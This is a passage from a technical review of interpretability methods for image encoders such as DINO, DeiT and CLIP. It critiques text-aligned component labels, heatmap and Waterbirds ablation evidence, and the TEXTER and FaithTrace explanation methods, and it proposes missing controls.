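Here $w_c$ is the classifier's vector for class $c$, and $J$ is the average derivative of the final representation with respect to the hidden layer. In a language model, words take the place of classes. Two models agree if the classes with similar directions in one also have similar directions in the other. This comparison doesn't require a map between the models because it uses only each model's list of neighbours.

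Murphy and Brostow trained a linear ImageNet classifier for each of 14 frozen DINO models and compared these with 23 language models on 161 class names. For each name, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours a vision model and a language model shared, then rescaled the result so that chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The last column converts the scores back into numbers of shared neighbours.

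| What they compared with the language models | Agreement | Shared neighbours out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DINO's ordinary activations | 0.215 | 2.6 |
| Jacobian-lens directions, random blocks and a new classifier | 0.174 | 2.3 |
| Jacobian-lens directions, trained blocks | 0.140 | 1.9 |
| Jacobian-lens directions, names shuffled | 0.014 | 0.8 |

The agreement of 0.140 can't be credited to what DINO's transformer blocks learned from images, because agreement rose when the researchers replaced the blocks' weights with random ones and fitted the classifier again. Given this random-block control, 0.140 isn't good evidence that DINO has learned a language-like arrangement of concepts, even though it is clearly higher than the agreement with shuffled names. Agreement also declined slightly as the DINO models got larger.

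A likely explanation is that the residual stream carries vectors through random blocks almost unchanged, so the directions stay close to the classifier's class vectors. Classes that look alike tend to get similar vectors from any classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, and such classes often have related names.

The control applies only to these directions. Ordinary activations agreed with language models more closely, at 0.215, but the study gives no random-block figure for them, so it is unclear how much of that agreement came from DINO's training. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that the missing figure could be well above zero. They passed handwritten digits through untrained ResNets and trained a linear classifier on the output. The classifier identified between 83% and 98% of the digits, depending on the layer.

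The result also does not mean that self-supervised models in general lack such structure. V-JEPA 2, a video model that also learns without labels, agreed with supervised video models about as well as those models agreed with each other, and randomising its blocks sharply reduced the agreement. But its classifier contains four attention layers, and it was compared with other video models instead of language models. For 19 supervised vision transformers, including DeiT, agreement with language models was 0.245, and randomising their blocks made their directions 3.5 times less effective at changing predictions.

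In one experiment, Murphy and Brostow compared several CLIP-style models with each other, using the text encoder's word vectors as the classifier. Image encoders with random weights agreed about as well (0.40 to 0.77) as trained ones (0.41 to 0.64), so the text encoder alone was evidently enough to make them look alike. CLIP's text vectors also supply the vocabulary for every translated component of DINO or DeiT, so an apparent similarity between the two models' components could arise in the same way.

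### Controls for CLIP aligners

Balasubramanian and colleagues report no comparable control for their aligners. Two such controls would take little compute. In a shuffled-pair control, the aligner would have to predict CLIP's vector for a different, randomly chosen image. In a random-encoder control, the aligner would receive the contributions of an untrained DeiT.

Training an aligner on shuffled pairs would give the cosine distances in the DeiT test a baseline, which they currently lack. Such an aligner can learn nothing about individual images, so the best it can do is output CLIP's average vector for every image. That may already score well. If CLIP's vectors have length 1 and two random images have an average cosine similarity of $c$, the average vector has length $\sqrt c$, and its average similarity to the images is also $\sqrt c$. With $c=0.5$, for example, that similarity would be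 0.71, a cosine distance of 0.29. The shared map's 0.23 would then be only a modest improvement on ignoring the image.

The random encoder would be a harder baseline to beat, because even untrained layers pass on a good deal of information about colour and shape. If its components got labels as coherent as DeiT's, the labels would have to come from the images and CLIP. One could also fit a new classifier to the untrained encoder and repeat the reference test on it. A match rate near 0.185 would mean that the test measures something other than how accurately the labels describe what DeiT has learned.

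## Tests that use CLIP as the judge

Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their components with CLIP's image-text similarities so that they could check labels such as "striped pattern" and include encoders without class vectors. They also used the components to search for images and draw heatmaps, some of which can be checked without CLIP.

### A score for each component and feature

TextSpan's lists of texts are awkward when several heads share a role or one head has several roles. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore gave each component a score for each feature. A feature is a general property, such as colour or location, represented by a few example texts. The texts for location are sea, beach, forest, desert, city, sky and marsh, and those for shape are triangular, rectangular, circular and octagon. They describe the choice of texts as arbitrary.

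The score takes three steps:

1. Encode the example texts with CLIP and orthogonalise them, which means replacing them with directions $b_1,\dots,b_k$ that span the same space but stand at right angles. This keeps overlapping texts from counting twice.
2. For every image $x$ in ImageNet's validation set, project the component's mapped contribution onto each direction, and do the same with the sum of all the mapped contributions.
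3. For each direction, correlate the two projections over the images, then average the correlations.

In symbols, the score of component $i$ for feature $p$ is

$$s_{i,p}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{corr}_x\Big(\big\langle f_i(c_i),\,b_j\big\rangle,\ \big\langle \textstyle\sum_m f_m(c_m),\,b_j\big\rangle\Big).$$

Suppose location had just two example texts, "beach" at $(1,0)$ and "forest" at $(0.6,0.8)$. Subtracting the part of "forest" that lies along "beach" leaves the direction $(0,1)$. The table gives the projections for four invented images.

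| Image | Whole | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| open beach | (3, 0) | (0.3, 0) | (2, 1) |
| beach with pine trees | (3, 2) | (0.3, 0.2) | (2, 0) |
| city street | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| forest | (1, 2) | (0.1, 0.2) | (0, 1) |
| **Correlations with the whole** | | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| **Score** | | 1 | 0.5 |

Head A gets the highest possible score although it supplies only a tenth of the whole. Head B supplies most of the difference between beaches and other places, but it ranks lower because it doesn't follow the forest direction. A high score therefore means that a component varies together with the whole, but removing it might still change very little.

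The score also depends on how one orthogonalises the texts, which the paper's pseudocode doesn't specify. Starting from "forest" instead of "beach" would raise head B's score from 0.5 to 0.62 with the same images and texts. Even an irrelevant component tends to score above zero, because each component is part of the whole. If DeiT's 65 components and the leftover vector were independent and varied equally, each would have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{66}\approx0.12$ with their sum.

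### Agreement with CLIP's similarities

To validate the score, the researchers computed a second score using CLIP as the standard. For a text such as "forest", they measured the cosine similarity of the text's vector to the component's mapped contribution and to CLIP's image vector. They correlated the two similarities over images, then averaged the correlations over the feature's texts. The result measures how well the component alone could sort images by that feature, assuming CLIP sorts them correctly.

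They then ranked the components by each of the two scores and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The last column shows the same comparison for the order of the features within each component.

| Encoder | Animal | Location | Colour | Person | Shape | Pattern | Texture | Mean | Order of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
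| DeiT | 0.774 | 0.818 | 0.679 | 0.596 | 0.764 | 0.597 | 0.563 | 0.684 | 0.531 |
| DINO | 0.781 | 0.833 | 0.663 | 0.742 | 0.706 | 0.680 | 0.657 | 0.723 | 0.714 |
| DINOv2 | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.751 | 0.714 | 0.510 | 0.597 | 0.614 | 0.703 | 0.716 |
| Swin | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.795 | 0.780 | 0.739 | 0.760 | 0.720 | 0.801 | 0.628 |
| MaxViT | 0.911 | 0.901 | 0.872 | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.803 | 0.832 | 0.849 | 0.681 |

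Agreement is highest for animals and locations and generally weaker for texture and pattern. It is lowest for shape in DINOv2, at 0.510. Both rankings depend on the aligner and on four arbitrary texts, so this low figure does not show that DINOv2 neglects shape.

The high means for Swin and MaxViT are puzzling, because the same paper reports that individual components in these two models don't respond strongly to any feature. This may be because some components carry more of the overall signal. Both scores would then rank those components near the top for every feature, so the rankings would agree even if no component were specialised. This wouldn't affect the order of features within a component, and agreement on that order is lower in both models. But that agreement could also be inflated if features such as "animal" score highly for every component. Subtracting each component's average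 score and each feature's average score before comparing would deal with both problems.

A more basic difficulty is that the two scores are almost the same calculation. One compares the component's mapped contribution with the sum of the mapped contributions, and the other compares it with CLIP's vector. CompAlign trained the maps to make that sum and CLIP's vector point the same way, so with a perfect fit the scores would differ only in details such as the orthogonalisation and the treatment of vector lengths.

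A wrong label could pass this test. In the earlier example, the encoder recorded grass but not cows, and the aligner sent the grass signal to the cow axis. A head that carried this signal would have a correlation of 1 with the whole mapped representation along that axis, and of 0.8 with CLIP's cow signal, so it would count as a cow head by both measures. The rank correlations are therefore good evidence that the score can stand in for a comparison with CLIP, but only weak evidence about what the encoder's components do. Human annotations would be a better standard. RIVAL10, the dataset that Moayeri and colleagues used, has them for attributes such as wings and wheels, so researchers could use it to grade maps learned from CLIP.

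### Searching with text

To search for images by text, Balasubramanian and colleagues add up the mapped contributions of the components that score highest for a feature, then rank images by the cosine similarity between this sum and the text's vector. In one figure, they sort DeiT's components by their score for location and show the three images closest to "forest" and the three closest to "beach" for each successive group of three components. The images become less relevant as the score falls, but a sizeable share of the groups return suitable ones. The researchers take this as a reason to use a continuous score instead of naming a single location head.

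Readers can see whether a picture shows a forest, so CLIP doesn't grade this test. But the aligner still does the matching. A head that responds to green, leafy texture could find forests as well as one that responds to places, because the aligner can map anything that usually accompanies forests towards "forest". The paper gives no success rate for the search, so the evidence consists of examples.

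### Searching with a reference image

An image search can avoid text by starting from a reference image. For each head they examined in CLIP, Gandelsman and colleagues looked for the images whose contributions from that head had the largest inner product with the reference image's. In their example, a colour head returned pictures of black-and-white objects, and a counting head returned pictures with two objects.

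Balasubramanian and colleagues did something similar with small groups of components from other encoders. To find components for a feature $p$, they looked for the largest gap between its score and the highest score for any other feature,

$$\min_{p'\neq p}\,(s_{i,p}-s_{i,p'}).$$

A component that scores 0.6 for pattern and 0.55 for fabric has a gap of 0.05. One that scores 0.3 for pattern and at most 0.1 for anything else has a gap of 0.2, so it is chosen first. The researchers then added up the chosen components' unmapped contributions and ranked images by cosine similarity to the reference.

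For a handbag with a leopard print, the pattern components returned leopards, while the fabric components returned other bags made of similar glossy material. For a ball with a spiral pattern, one group returned spirals and another returned objects of the same shape.

The paper argues that the specialisation can't be a result of the alignment, because this search takes place in the model's own space. The argument has some merit, because the search compares vectors that haven't been mapped into CLIP space. If a group of components places the handbag near leopards, it does so in the original encoder. The search can also expose one kind of alignment error. CompAlign could label two heads with identical contributions "pattern" and "fabric", but the search would return the same images for both. In the handbag example, the two groups returned different images, so they must differ in the encoder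 itself.

But the aligner chose these three components from DeiT's 65, and there are 43,680 possible sets of three. Any small set presumably captures some aspects of an image and not others, so a random set might also return images that share something recognisable with the reference. To show that the labels are informative, the paper would have to show that the components labelled "pattern" find matching patterns more often than random components do, but it doesn't make this comparison.

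The researchers also tuned the number of components separately for each reference image, so that the resulting images would resemble the reference in some way without being similar overall. They settled on about nine components for Swin and MaxViT and about three for the other models. Choosing the number this way favours results that look specialised, because it excludes images that resemble the reference in every respect. The examples do show that some groups of components respond to different aspects of an image. Measuring how common such groups are, and how often their labels are right, would require a fixed number of components, reference images chosen in advance and annotated attributes.

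### Heatmaps

Each component's contribution is also a sum over the tokens that the component received. A linear map preserves this sum, so for a text vector $u$,

$$u^{\top}f_i(c_i)=\sum_t u^{\top}f_i(c_{i,t}).$$

Plotting each term at its token's position gives a heatmap of where the component's evidence for the text came from. Gandelsman and colleagues did this in CLIP, which needs no aligner, for a head whose labels were locations. With the text "Photo taken in Paris, France", the heatmap highlighted the patches on the Eiffel Tower. Balasubramanian and colleagues show similar heatmaps for other models, using the scores to choose the head for each feature. In their DeiT examples, the highlighted regions match the texts.

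However, a late token may contain information from elsewhere in the photograph, and how much this matters seems to vary between encoders. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) connected image encoders to language models and tested whether the concepts active at a token matched the patch at that position. With a small Gemma model, localisation accuracy was 0.927 for DINOv2, 0.702 for I-JEPA (another self-supervised encoder) and 0.201 for CLIP. In one example, a CLIP token activated the "cat" feature although the cat was in other patches. CLIP did better with some other language models but stayed well behind DINOv2.

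This suggests that positions in a DINOv2 heatmap are more trustworthy than those in a CLIP heatmap. Model size may matter too. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), which examines explanations based on decoding individual patches, classes the large version of DINOv2 as unexplainable with either of two classifiers on top, but not the small or base version.

### Comparing heatmaps with object masks

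Segmentation is the only test in this group whose correct answers don't come from CLIP. ImageNet-Segmentation contains 4,276 photographs from 445 categories, each with an annotated mask of the object. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) used it to evaluate heatmaps with three measures. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels correctly assigned to object or background when the heatmap's mean value is the cutoff. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover. Mean average precision (mAP) uses the heatmap's values without a cutoff.

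Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their heatmaps with those from two earlier methods. GradCAM weights a late layer's activations by how strongly they affect the score for a class. Chefer and colleagues' method traces relevance for the class back through every attention layer. All figures are percentages.

| Encoder | Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Mapped contributions | 77.2 | 52.9 | 83.1 |
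| DeiT | Chefer and colleagues | 73.1 | 47.9 | 78.7 |
| DeiT | GradCAM | 65.3 | 46.3 | 71.3 |
| DINO | Mapped contributions | 75.8 | 48.6 | 81.1 |
| DINO | Chefer and colleagues | 73.1 | 45.4 | 80.8 |
| DINO | GradCAM | 70.5 | 43.1 | 74.8 |
| Swin | Mapped contributions | 71.4 | 43.4 | 76.2 |
| Swin | GradCAM | 59.7 | 23.6 | 53.7 |
| MaxViT | Mapped contributions | 71.6 | 42.4 | 72.4 |
| MaxViT | GradCAM | 47.3 | 17.1 | 42.4 |

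The mapped contributions score highest in every comparison, although for DINO they beat the method of Chefer and colleagues by only 0.3 points on mAP. The code for that method doesn't support Swin or MaxViT, so the only comparison for those models is with GradCAM, which hardly works on them. The DeiT scores are close to the 75.2, 54.5 and 81.6 that Gandelsman and colleagues obtained for CLIP itself, so the mapping doesn't seem to lose much accuracy in locating objects.

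But finding the object is easier than naming it. Most ImageNet photographs have one main subject, so a heatmap that highlights the subject regardless of the text can score well. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and doesn't use a class or text. In tests by Chefer and colleagues, it reached 73.5% pixel accuracy, 55.4% mIoU and 84.8% mAP on an ordinary supervised vision transformer. Its mIoU and mAP were higher than those for DeiT's mapped contributions. Rollout did much worse on CLIP, with a pixel accuracy of 60.6%, so its score on one model doesn't reliably predict its score on another. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't report rollout for DeiT or DINO, where it would have been the most useful baseline.

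Their segmentation results don't include DINOv2, but there is evidence that it can locate objects without text. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) made masks directly from the attention maps of DeiT III (a later version of DeiT), CLIP and DINOv2, and DINOv2's were the best. An accurate mask from a DINOv2 component labelled "dog" would therefore be weak evidence that "dog" is the right label.

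Gandelsman and colleagues partly addressed this in CLIP by subtracting the average heatmap over all ImageNet class descriptions, which removes whatever is highlighted for every class. A more direct check would be to repeat the segmentation with the wrong class names and measure how far the scores fall. It would be even better to use photographs with two different objects, because the heatmap would have to move when the text changes. Chefer and colleagues tried this on a few images, and most of the older methods produced nearly the same heatmap for both objects.

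## Tests that change the model's features

An accurate heatmap shows where a component gets its information, but the encoder may not use that information to classify the picture. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change part of the representation and see whether the predictions change. They have tried this on whole layers and on groups of components with the same label. More recently, they have shifted an encoder's entire feature vector towards the meaning of a phrase.

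### Removing layers from the end

Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the last layer's contribution with its average over the dataset, then did the same with the last two layers, the last three and so on back to the first layer. They measured ImageNet accuracy after each step. The test doesn't use an aligner, so translation errors can't affect it.

| Encoder | Training images | Captions or labels | When accuracy reaches zero |
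|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | subset of LAION-2B, from the web | captions | within the last few layers |
| DINOv2 | 142 million curated images | none | within the last few layers |
| DINO | ImageNet | none | after more than half the layers |
| DeiT, Swin, MaxViT | ImageNet | class labels | after more than half the layers |

Training on captions doesn't explain the difference, since DINOv2 behaves like CLIP but was trained without them. DINO behaves like the supervised models, although it had no labels. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the training data, and that models trained on ImageNet encode the features useful for classifying ImageNet redundantly across many layers. MaxViT, which has the most layers, lost hardly any accuracy when its last four layers were removed.

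The training data may well be the reason, but six models are too few to isolate it. Four were trained on ImageNet photographs, and the other two, CLIP and DINOv2, also differ from them in other ways. CLIP learned from captions, and DINOv2 had the extra task with masked patches and cuts images into smaller patches than DINO does. Training a model with DINO's recipe on DINOv2's images, or the reverse, would show whether the data is the reason. Repeating the ablation on a different dataset would also help, because the early layers of the four ImageNet models may be unusually good at telling ImageNet's classes apart and much worse at, say, satellite images.

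The evidence also doesn't quite support the word "redundantly". A slow decline shows that the early layers' contributions are enough to classify many images without the late ones. The late layers may repeat the same information or add different evidence for the same class. Removing the early layers and keeping the late ones would help distinguish these possibilities. The early layers of DINOv2 may still matter despite the quick collapse, since they may act through the later ones.

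### Removing location components on Waterbirds

If several components do the same job, removing one may change nothing, so Balasubramanian and colleagues removed ten at a time. They built a new version of Waterbirds by pasting cut-out birds onto backgrounds of land or water. They left out background photographs that already contained a bird, since these would have made some labels wrong.

For each encoder, they chose the ten components whose score for "location" most exceeded their score for "bird". They ablated all ten the same way they had ablated the layers. The table gives accuracy before and after ablation, in percent. The last column is the average accuracy on usual backgrounds minus the average on unusual ones, calculated from the other four columns.

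| Encoder | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Landbird on land | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 83.2 → 94.3 | 98.5 → 94.4 | 98.2 → 95.6 | 16.8 → 2.3 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 98.1 | 97.1 → 97.8 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 100.0 → 99.7 | 2.8 → 1.4 |
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 78.7 → 88.6 | 98.5 → 97.1 | 99.1 → 98.0 | 22.8 → 12.5 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 89.3 → 92.3 | 98.9 → 98.9 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 12.8 → 9.5 |
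| MaxViT | 79.6 → 81.4 | 77.7 → 83.2 | 95.9 → 94.2 | 97.0 → 96.1 | 17.8 → 12.9 |
| CLIP | 50.7 → 74.6 | 53.4 → 74.4 | 92.0 → 81.4 | 94.8 → 85.7 | 41.4 → 9.1 |

Accuracy on the worst of the four groups rose in every model. It went from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO, 96.7% to 97.8% in DINOv2, 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT and 50.7% to 74.4% in CLIP. DINO's improvement is the most interesting for image-only encoders because its errors in the worst group fell by more than half. DINOv2 had little room to improve because it already made so few errors. The gains in Swin and MaxViT were smaller, perhaps because ten components are 15% of those analyzed in DINO but only 7% in Swin and 6% in MaxViT.

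The ablation raised accuracy for both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. If it had simply made the models more likely to predict "waterbird", accuracy would have fallen for landbirds on water. Accuracy for birds on their usual background fell slightly in most models, and by about ten points in CLIP. These changes would be expected from removing information about the background, which helps when it matches the bird and hurts when it doesn't.

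The losses could also have occurred because the ten components carried some information about the birds. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that removing the background from pretrained representations of Waterbirds isn't straightforward, even when the features to remove are known exactly, because they are entangled with others. Testing the same birds on a plain grey background would show how much removing the components may have hurt recognition of the birds themselves, since any loss of accuracy there couldn't come from losing a helpful background.

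Comparing accuracy between encoders is riskier than comparing one encoder's accuracy before and after the change. Balasubramanian and colleagues call the experiment zero-shot but don't specify how images were classified as "waterbird" or "landbird" for models without a text encoder. The starting accuracies, such as 50.7% for CLIP and 96.7% for DINOv2, may therefore depend as much on the classifier as on the encoder.

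### Whether the labels deserve the credit

The researchers chose the components using the aligner but measured the effect on the predictions, so the result supports the labels better than agreement with CLIP does. At least in DINO, components that the translation associates with places seem to influence decisions as a background would.

"Location" may still be the wrong word for what these components respond to. A component that responds only to blue could get a high score for location because blue is associated with the sea, and removing it would also reduce the influence of the background. The experiment tests only this label, so it doesn't show whether "pattern", "shape" or "fabric" are accurate.

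Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, found that the heads responsible for CLIP's mistakes on Waterbirds were different from the heads that helped most when CLIP had to name the background. They located the heads behind the mistakes without using text. Among birds on unusual backgrounds, they compared which heads pushed towards the right answer when CLIP was wrong and when it was right. Ablating these heads reduced CLIP's ability to recognise the background much less than ablating the background heads did.

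Yeo and colleagues conclude that some heads encode the association between a background and a kind of bird, rather than the background itself. A list of place names from TextSpan doesn't distinguish the two. One could check this for DINO by training a small classifier to tell land from water, then ablating the ten location components. If the classifier still worked well, the "location" label would be at best partly right.

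Even the claim that these ten components are special needs a control, and Balasubramanian and colleagues report none. Gandelsman and colleagues raised the large CLIP model's worst-group accuracy by 25 points by ablating location heads, but the best of five random choices of heads also raised it by ten. If the same proportion held for DINO, more than four of the 11 points it gained would have nothing to do with the labels.

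Removing heads can improve CLIP even when nobody has looked at what they respond to. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) suppressed heads by cutting the attention they give to image patches to a tenth and rescaling the weights. In a Chinese version of CLIP with 144 heads, suppressing the most harmful one raised average recall in an image search from 79.9% to 81.1%. When they suppressed every head whose individual removal had helped, recall on separate test images rose from 81.1% to 82.6%. An automated search for the best combination of heads to suppress raised the ImageNet accuracy of ordinary CLIP models by 1 to 1.5 points. Lin and colleagues chose these heads for their effect on the results, not at random, but an improvement after ablation still isn't enough to show that a label is correct.

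I doubt this kind of general improvement explains all of DINO's gain, which is far larger. Yeo and colleagues also report that their correction worked poorly on random heads, but the correction ablates some heads and strengthens useful directions in others, so this comparison doesn't test ablation alone. When they repeated the ablation of location heads chosen with TextSpan, accuracy in the worst group rose from 44.5% to 61.8% in the large CLIP model, a smaller gain than Gandelsman and colleagues found.

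For image-only encoders, a good control would repeat the ablation with many random sets of ten components from the same layers as the originals, because late components tend to have larger direct effects. Two more specific controls would be even more useful:

- **Components with another label.** Removing ten "shape" components should not shrink the gap between usual and unusual backgrounds nearly as much.
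- **Labels from a shuffled-pair aligner.** If ten components chosen with such an aligner worked as well as the originals, the translation would have contributed nothing.

### TEXTER

The Waterbirds experiment tests a label by removing components. Two newer methods, TEXTER and FaithTrace, work on the whole feature vector and look for the phrase that explains a single prediction. Both address the objection that aligner-based descriptions name what is visible instead of what drives the prediction. In an example from Yamauchi and colleagues, a classifier detects a person in a photograph. Text-to-Concept explains this with "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", while TEXTER gives "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression".

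TEXTER works in four steps:

1. It scores each number $z_j$ in the feature vector by how much it contributed to the predicted class, using a method called integrated gradients. If $F_c$ is the score for class $c$, the contribution is
$$s_j=z_j\cdot\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial F_c\big(\tfrac mM z\big)}{\partial z_j},$$
which averages the effect of $z_j$ over $M=100$ points between the zero vector and $z$. For a linear classifier, it is simply $z_j$ times its weight.
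2. It keeps the six numbers with the highest scores.
3. It generates an artificial picture, the concept image, that makes these six as large as possible.
4. It runs the classifier on the concept image, maps the resulting features into CLIP space with the affine aligner, and picks the closest phrases from a list of 130.

Language models write the list for each prediction. One suggests 100 phrases for the class, and another suggests 30 after looking at the photograph.

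On transformers, the method needs a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the feature vector as a combination of a few active features from a much larger learned set. The small DINO model assigned only 8% of concept images to the class they were meant to represent without the autoencoder, and 89% with it. An ordinary vision transformer improved from 11% to 99%. Individual numbers in a transformer's final vector are evidently poor units of explanation. The autoencoder made results worse for ResNets, which did well without it.

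The paper's main evaluation isn't convincing because it measures how well each method's phrases match TEXTER's own concept images, and TEXTER chose its phrases to match those images. When Yamauchi and colleagues compared the phrases with the original photographs instead, Text-to-Concept scored highest for all five models. They acknowledge that such measures don't directly test whether a description names the cause of a decision.

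Another test comes closer, using CLIPSeg, a model that finds the part of an image matching a phrase, to mark the region for each explanation. The researchers then gradually deleted that region, or inserted it into a blank picture, and recorded the classifier's score. For the small DINO model, the average score during insertion was 0.47 for TEXTER, 0.45 for Text-to-Concept and 0.43 for random phrases. During deletion, where lower is better, the scores were 0.29, 0.33 and 0.32, in the same order. TEXTER did slightly better on both measures. The test also can't distinguish "cat body" from "striped pattern", because CLIPSeg marks nearly the same pixels for both.

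### FaithTrace and the directional derivative

The same three researchers developed FaithTrace in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*. It dispenses with the artificial pictures and calculates how the predicted class's score would change if the features moved towards a phrase. Suppose the aligner is $h(z)=W^\top z+b$. Let $\hat h$ and $\hat t$ be the mapped image vector and the phrase's text vector, both scaled to length 1, and let $s=\hat h^\top\hat t$ be their cosine similarity. The direction in the encoder's own space that increases $s$ fastest is

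$$v_t=\frac{\partial s}{\partial z}=\frac{1}{\|h(z)\|}\,W\big(\hat t-s\,\hat h\big).$$

If $g_c(z)$ is the classifier's score for class $c$, the directional derivative is the rate at which that score changes when the features start moving along $v_t$:

$$D_c(t)=\lim_{\delta\to0}\frac{g_c(z+\delta\hat v_t)-g_c(z)}{\delta}=\nabla g_c(z)^\top\hat v_t,\qquad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{\|v_t\|}.$$

A positive $D_c(t)$ means that making the features more like the phrase raises the score. FaithTrace calculates $D_c(t)$ for all 130 phrases and returns the highest. For a linear classifier, the gradient $\nabla g_c(z)$ is the class vector.

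In an invented example, an encoder has two features, one for cushions and one for whiskers, and the aligner leaves vectors unchanged. A photograph of a cat among cushions has the features $(4,3)$. The class vector for "cat" is $(0,1)$, so the classifier ignores cushions.

| Phrase | Text vector | Similarity to the image | Direction $\hat v_t$ | Derivative for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cushions" | (1, 0) | 0.8 | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.8 |
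| "whiskers" | (0, 1) | 0.6 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 |

Text-to-Concept would choose "cushions", which is more similar to the image, while FaithTrace would choose "whiskers", which better explains why the classifier labeled the image "cat".

The researchers compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows how often the top phrase had a negative derivative, meaning that its direction lowers the score of the predicted class.

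| Encoder | Random phrase | Text-to-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.0% | 43.8% | 30.9% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 39.0% | 25.4% | 3.6% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 35.4% | 29.9% | 2.3% |
| Vision transformer | 62.1% | 42.1% | 27.4% | 0.7% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (small transformer) | 78.7% | 48.7% | 62.5% | 4.2% |

For the DINO transformer, nearly half of Text-to-Concept's top descriptions point in a direction that lowers the predicted class's score, compared with 4.2% of FaithTrace's. TEXTER does better than Text-to-Concept on the other four encoders but worse on this one.

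### How much the 4.2% means

FaithTrace selects the phrase with the highest derivative, and its score in the table is based on that same derivative. Its top phrase can have a negative derivative only if all 130 phrases do, so the 4.2% is the share of photographs for which no phrase in the list had a positive derivative. This figure measures the list more than the method, and no other way of choosing from the same list could have scored better.

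The 48.7% needs care too, because a negative derivative doesn't necessarily mean that a description is irrelevant. In the example, "cushions" gets −0.8 although the classifier gives cushions no weight at all. Cosine similarity depends on proportions, so the quickest way to make the picture more like "cushions" is partly to take away whiskers. When the aligner leaves vectors unchanged and the class vector is $w_c$, the derivative has the same sign as

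$$w_c^\top\hat t-s\,\big(w_c^\top\hat h\big).$$

The second bracket is usually positive for the class that the model predicted, so the formula subtracts more when a phrase matches the image better, and Text-to-Concept chooses phrases because they match. This penalty probably also helps explain why random phrases score negative 79% of the time for the DINO transformer, even though the language models wrote them to suit the prediction. Compared with that baseline, 48.7% suggests that Text-to-Concept's descriptions contain some information about the decision. Moving the features along $W\hat t$ instead would remove the penalty, giving 0 for "cushions" and 1 for "whiskers" in the example.

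A second measure in the paper, the influence curve, moves the features towards a phrase by between 1% and 32% of their length and records the change in the classifier's confidence, which depends on the predicted class's lead over its closest rival. For the DINO transformer, moving towards Text-to-Concept's top three phrases lowered confidence slightly more than moving towards random ones (a total of −0.083 over the six steps, compared with −0.073). FaithTrace's phrases raised it by 0.110. This result counts against Text-to-Concept more than the derivative does. I suspect this is because a phrase like "feeding on ground" suits many birds, so moving towards it raises the rivals' scores as much as the predicted class's. But the curve is hardly an independent test, because it follows the same directions that FaithTrace selected for their effect on the class score.

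Both measures also get their directions from the aligner. If the aligner has mapped an encoder's grass direction to CLIP's cow direction, the direction it gives for "a cow" will largely be the encoder's grass direction. Moving along it may well raise the score for "ox", and FaithTrace would then identify "a cow" as the cause when the classifier had responded to grass. The method can show that a direction matters to the classifier, but it doesn't test whether the text describes that direction correctly.

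The researchers checked some of the names by eye. They shifted a photograph's features far along a phrase's direction and generated a picture whose features matched the shifted ones. The picture for "vibrant blue plumage" showed blue, feathery structures, and the one for "perched on rock" showed rocky textures. CLIP plays no part in judging these pictures, so they are useful evidence about the aligner, but there are only a handful of them. The researchers could measure an error rate by asking people to match a few hundred such pictures to phrases without telling them which phrase produced which picture.

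In another example, a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, and FaithTrace's explanation was "wetland habitat". This explanation is plausible because most training photographs of that heron show wetlands. One could test it directly by pasting the jay onto a different background, as in Waterbirds, and seeing whether the mistake disappears.

DINO's results in these studies also depend on the ImageNet classifier added to it, and a different task might rely on other features.

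Both papers class the work of Balasubramanian and colleagues with methods that describe an image's overall features instead of the reasons for a decision. That description fits the translated labels, but it fits the Waterbirds experiment less well, because that experiment measured effects on decisions directly. The two approaches could also be combined. With a linear classifier, component $i$ adds exactly $w_c^\top c_i$ to the score for class $c$, and the part of this that lies along a phrase's direction is $(w_c^\top\hat v_t)(\hat v_t^\top c_i)$. If this part were large for a "location" head in DINO, the head's label would be better supported than if the head merely correlated with the word, provided the aligner had named the direction correctly.

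## Comparing the parts of CLIP and image-only encoders without translation

The Waterbirds experiment and FaithTrace still depend on an aligner to choose which heads to remove or which way to move the features. Other researchers have compared CLIP with image-only encoders without mapping one to the other. They look at where heads attend, the geometry of the vectors that heads produce, or how a model's parts score against its own class vectors. These comparisons avoid distortion from an aligner, but they can rarely describe a DINO head in words.

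### Where the heads attend

In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared six vision transformers of the same size: a supervised model, CLIP, the self-supervised models DINO and MoCo-v3, and MAE and BEiT, which learn by filling in missing parts of images. They averaged each head's attention over 5,000 ImageNet photographs. All six models had offset local heads, in which every patch attends to a neighbour in one fixed direction, such as the patch just above it. This is probably because a transformer has no built-in way to check whether two features sit side by side in a particular arrangement, so it has to learn one.

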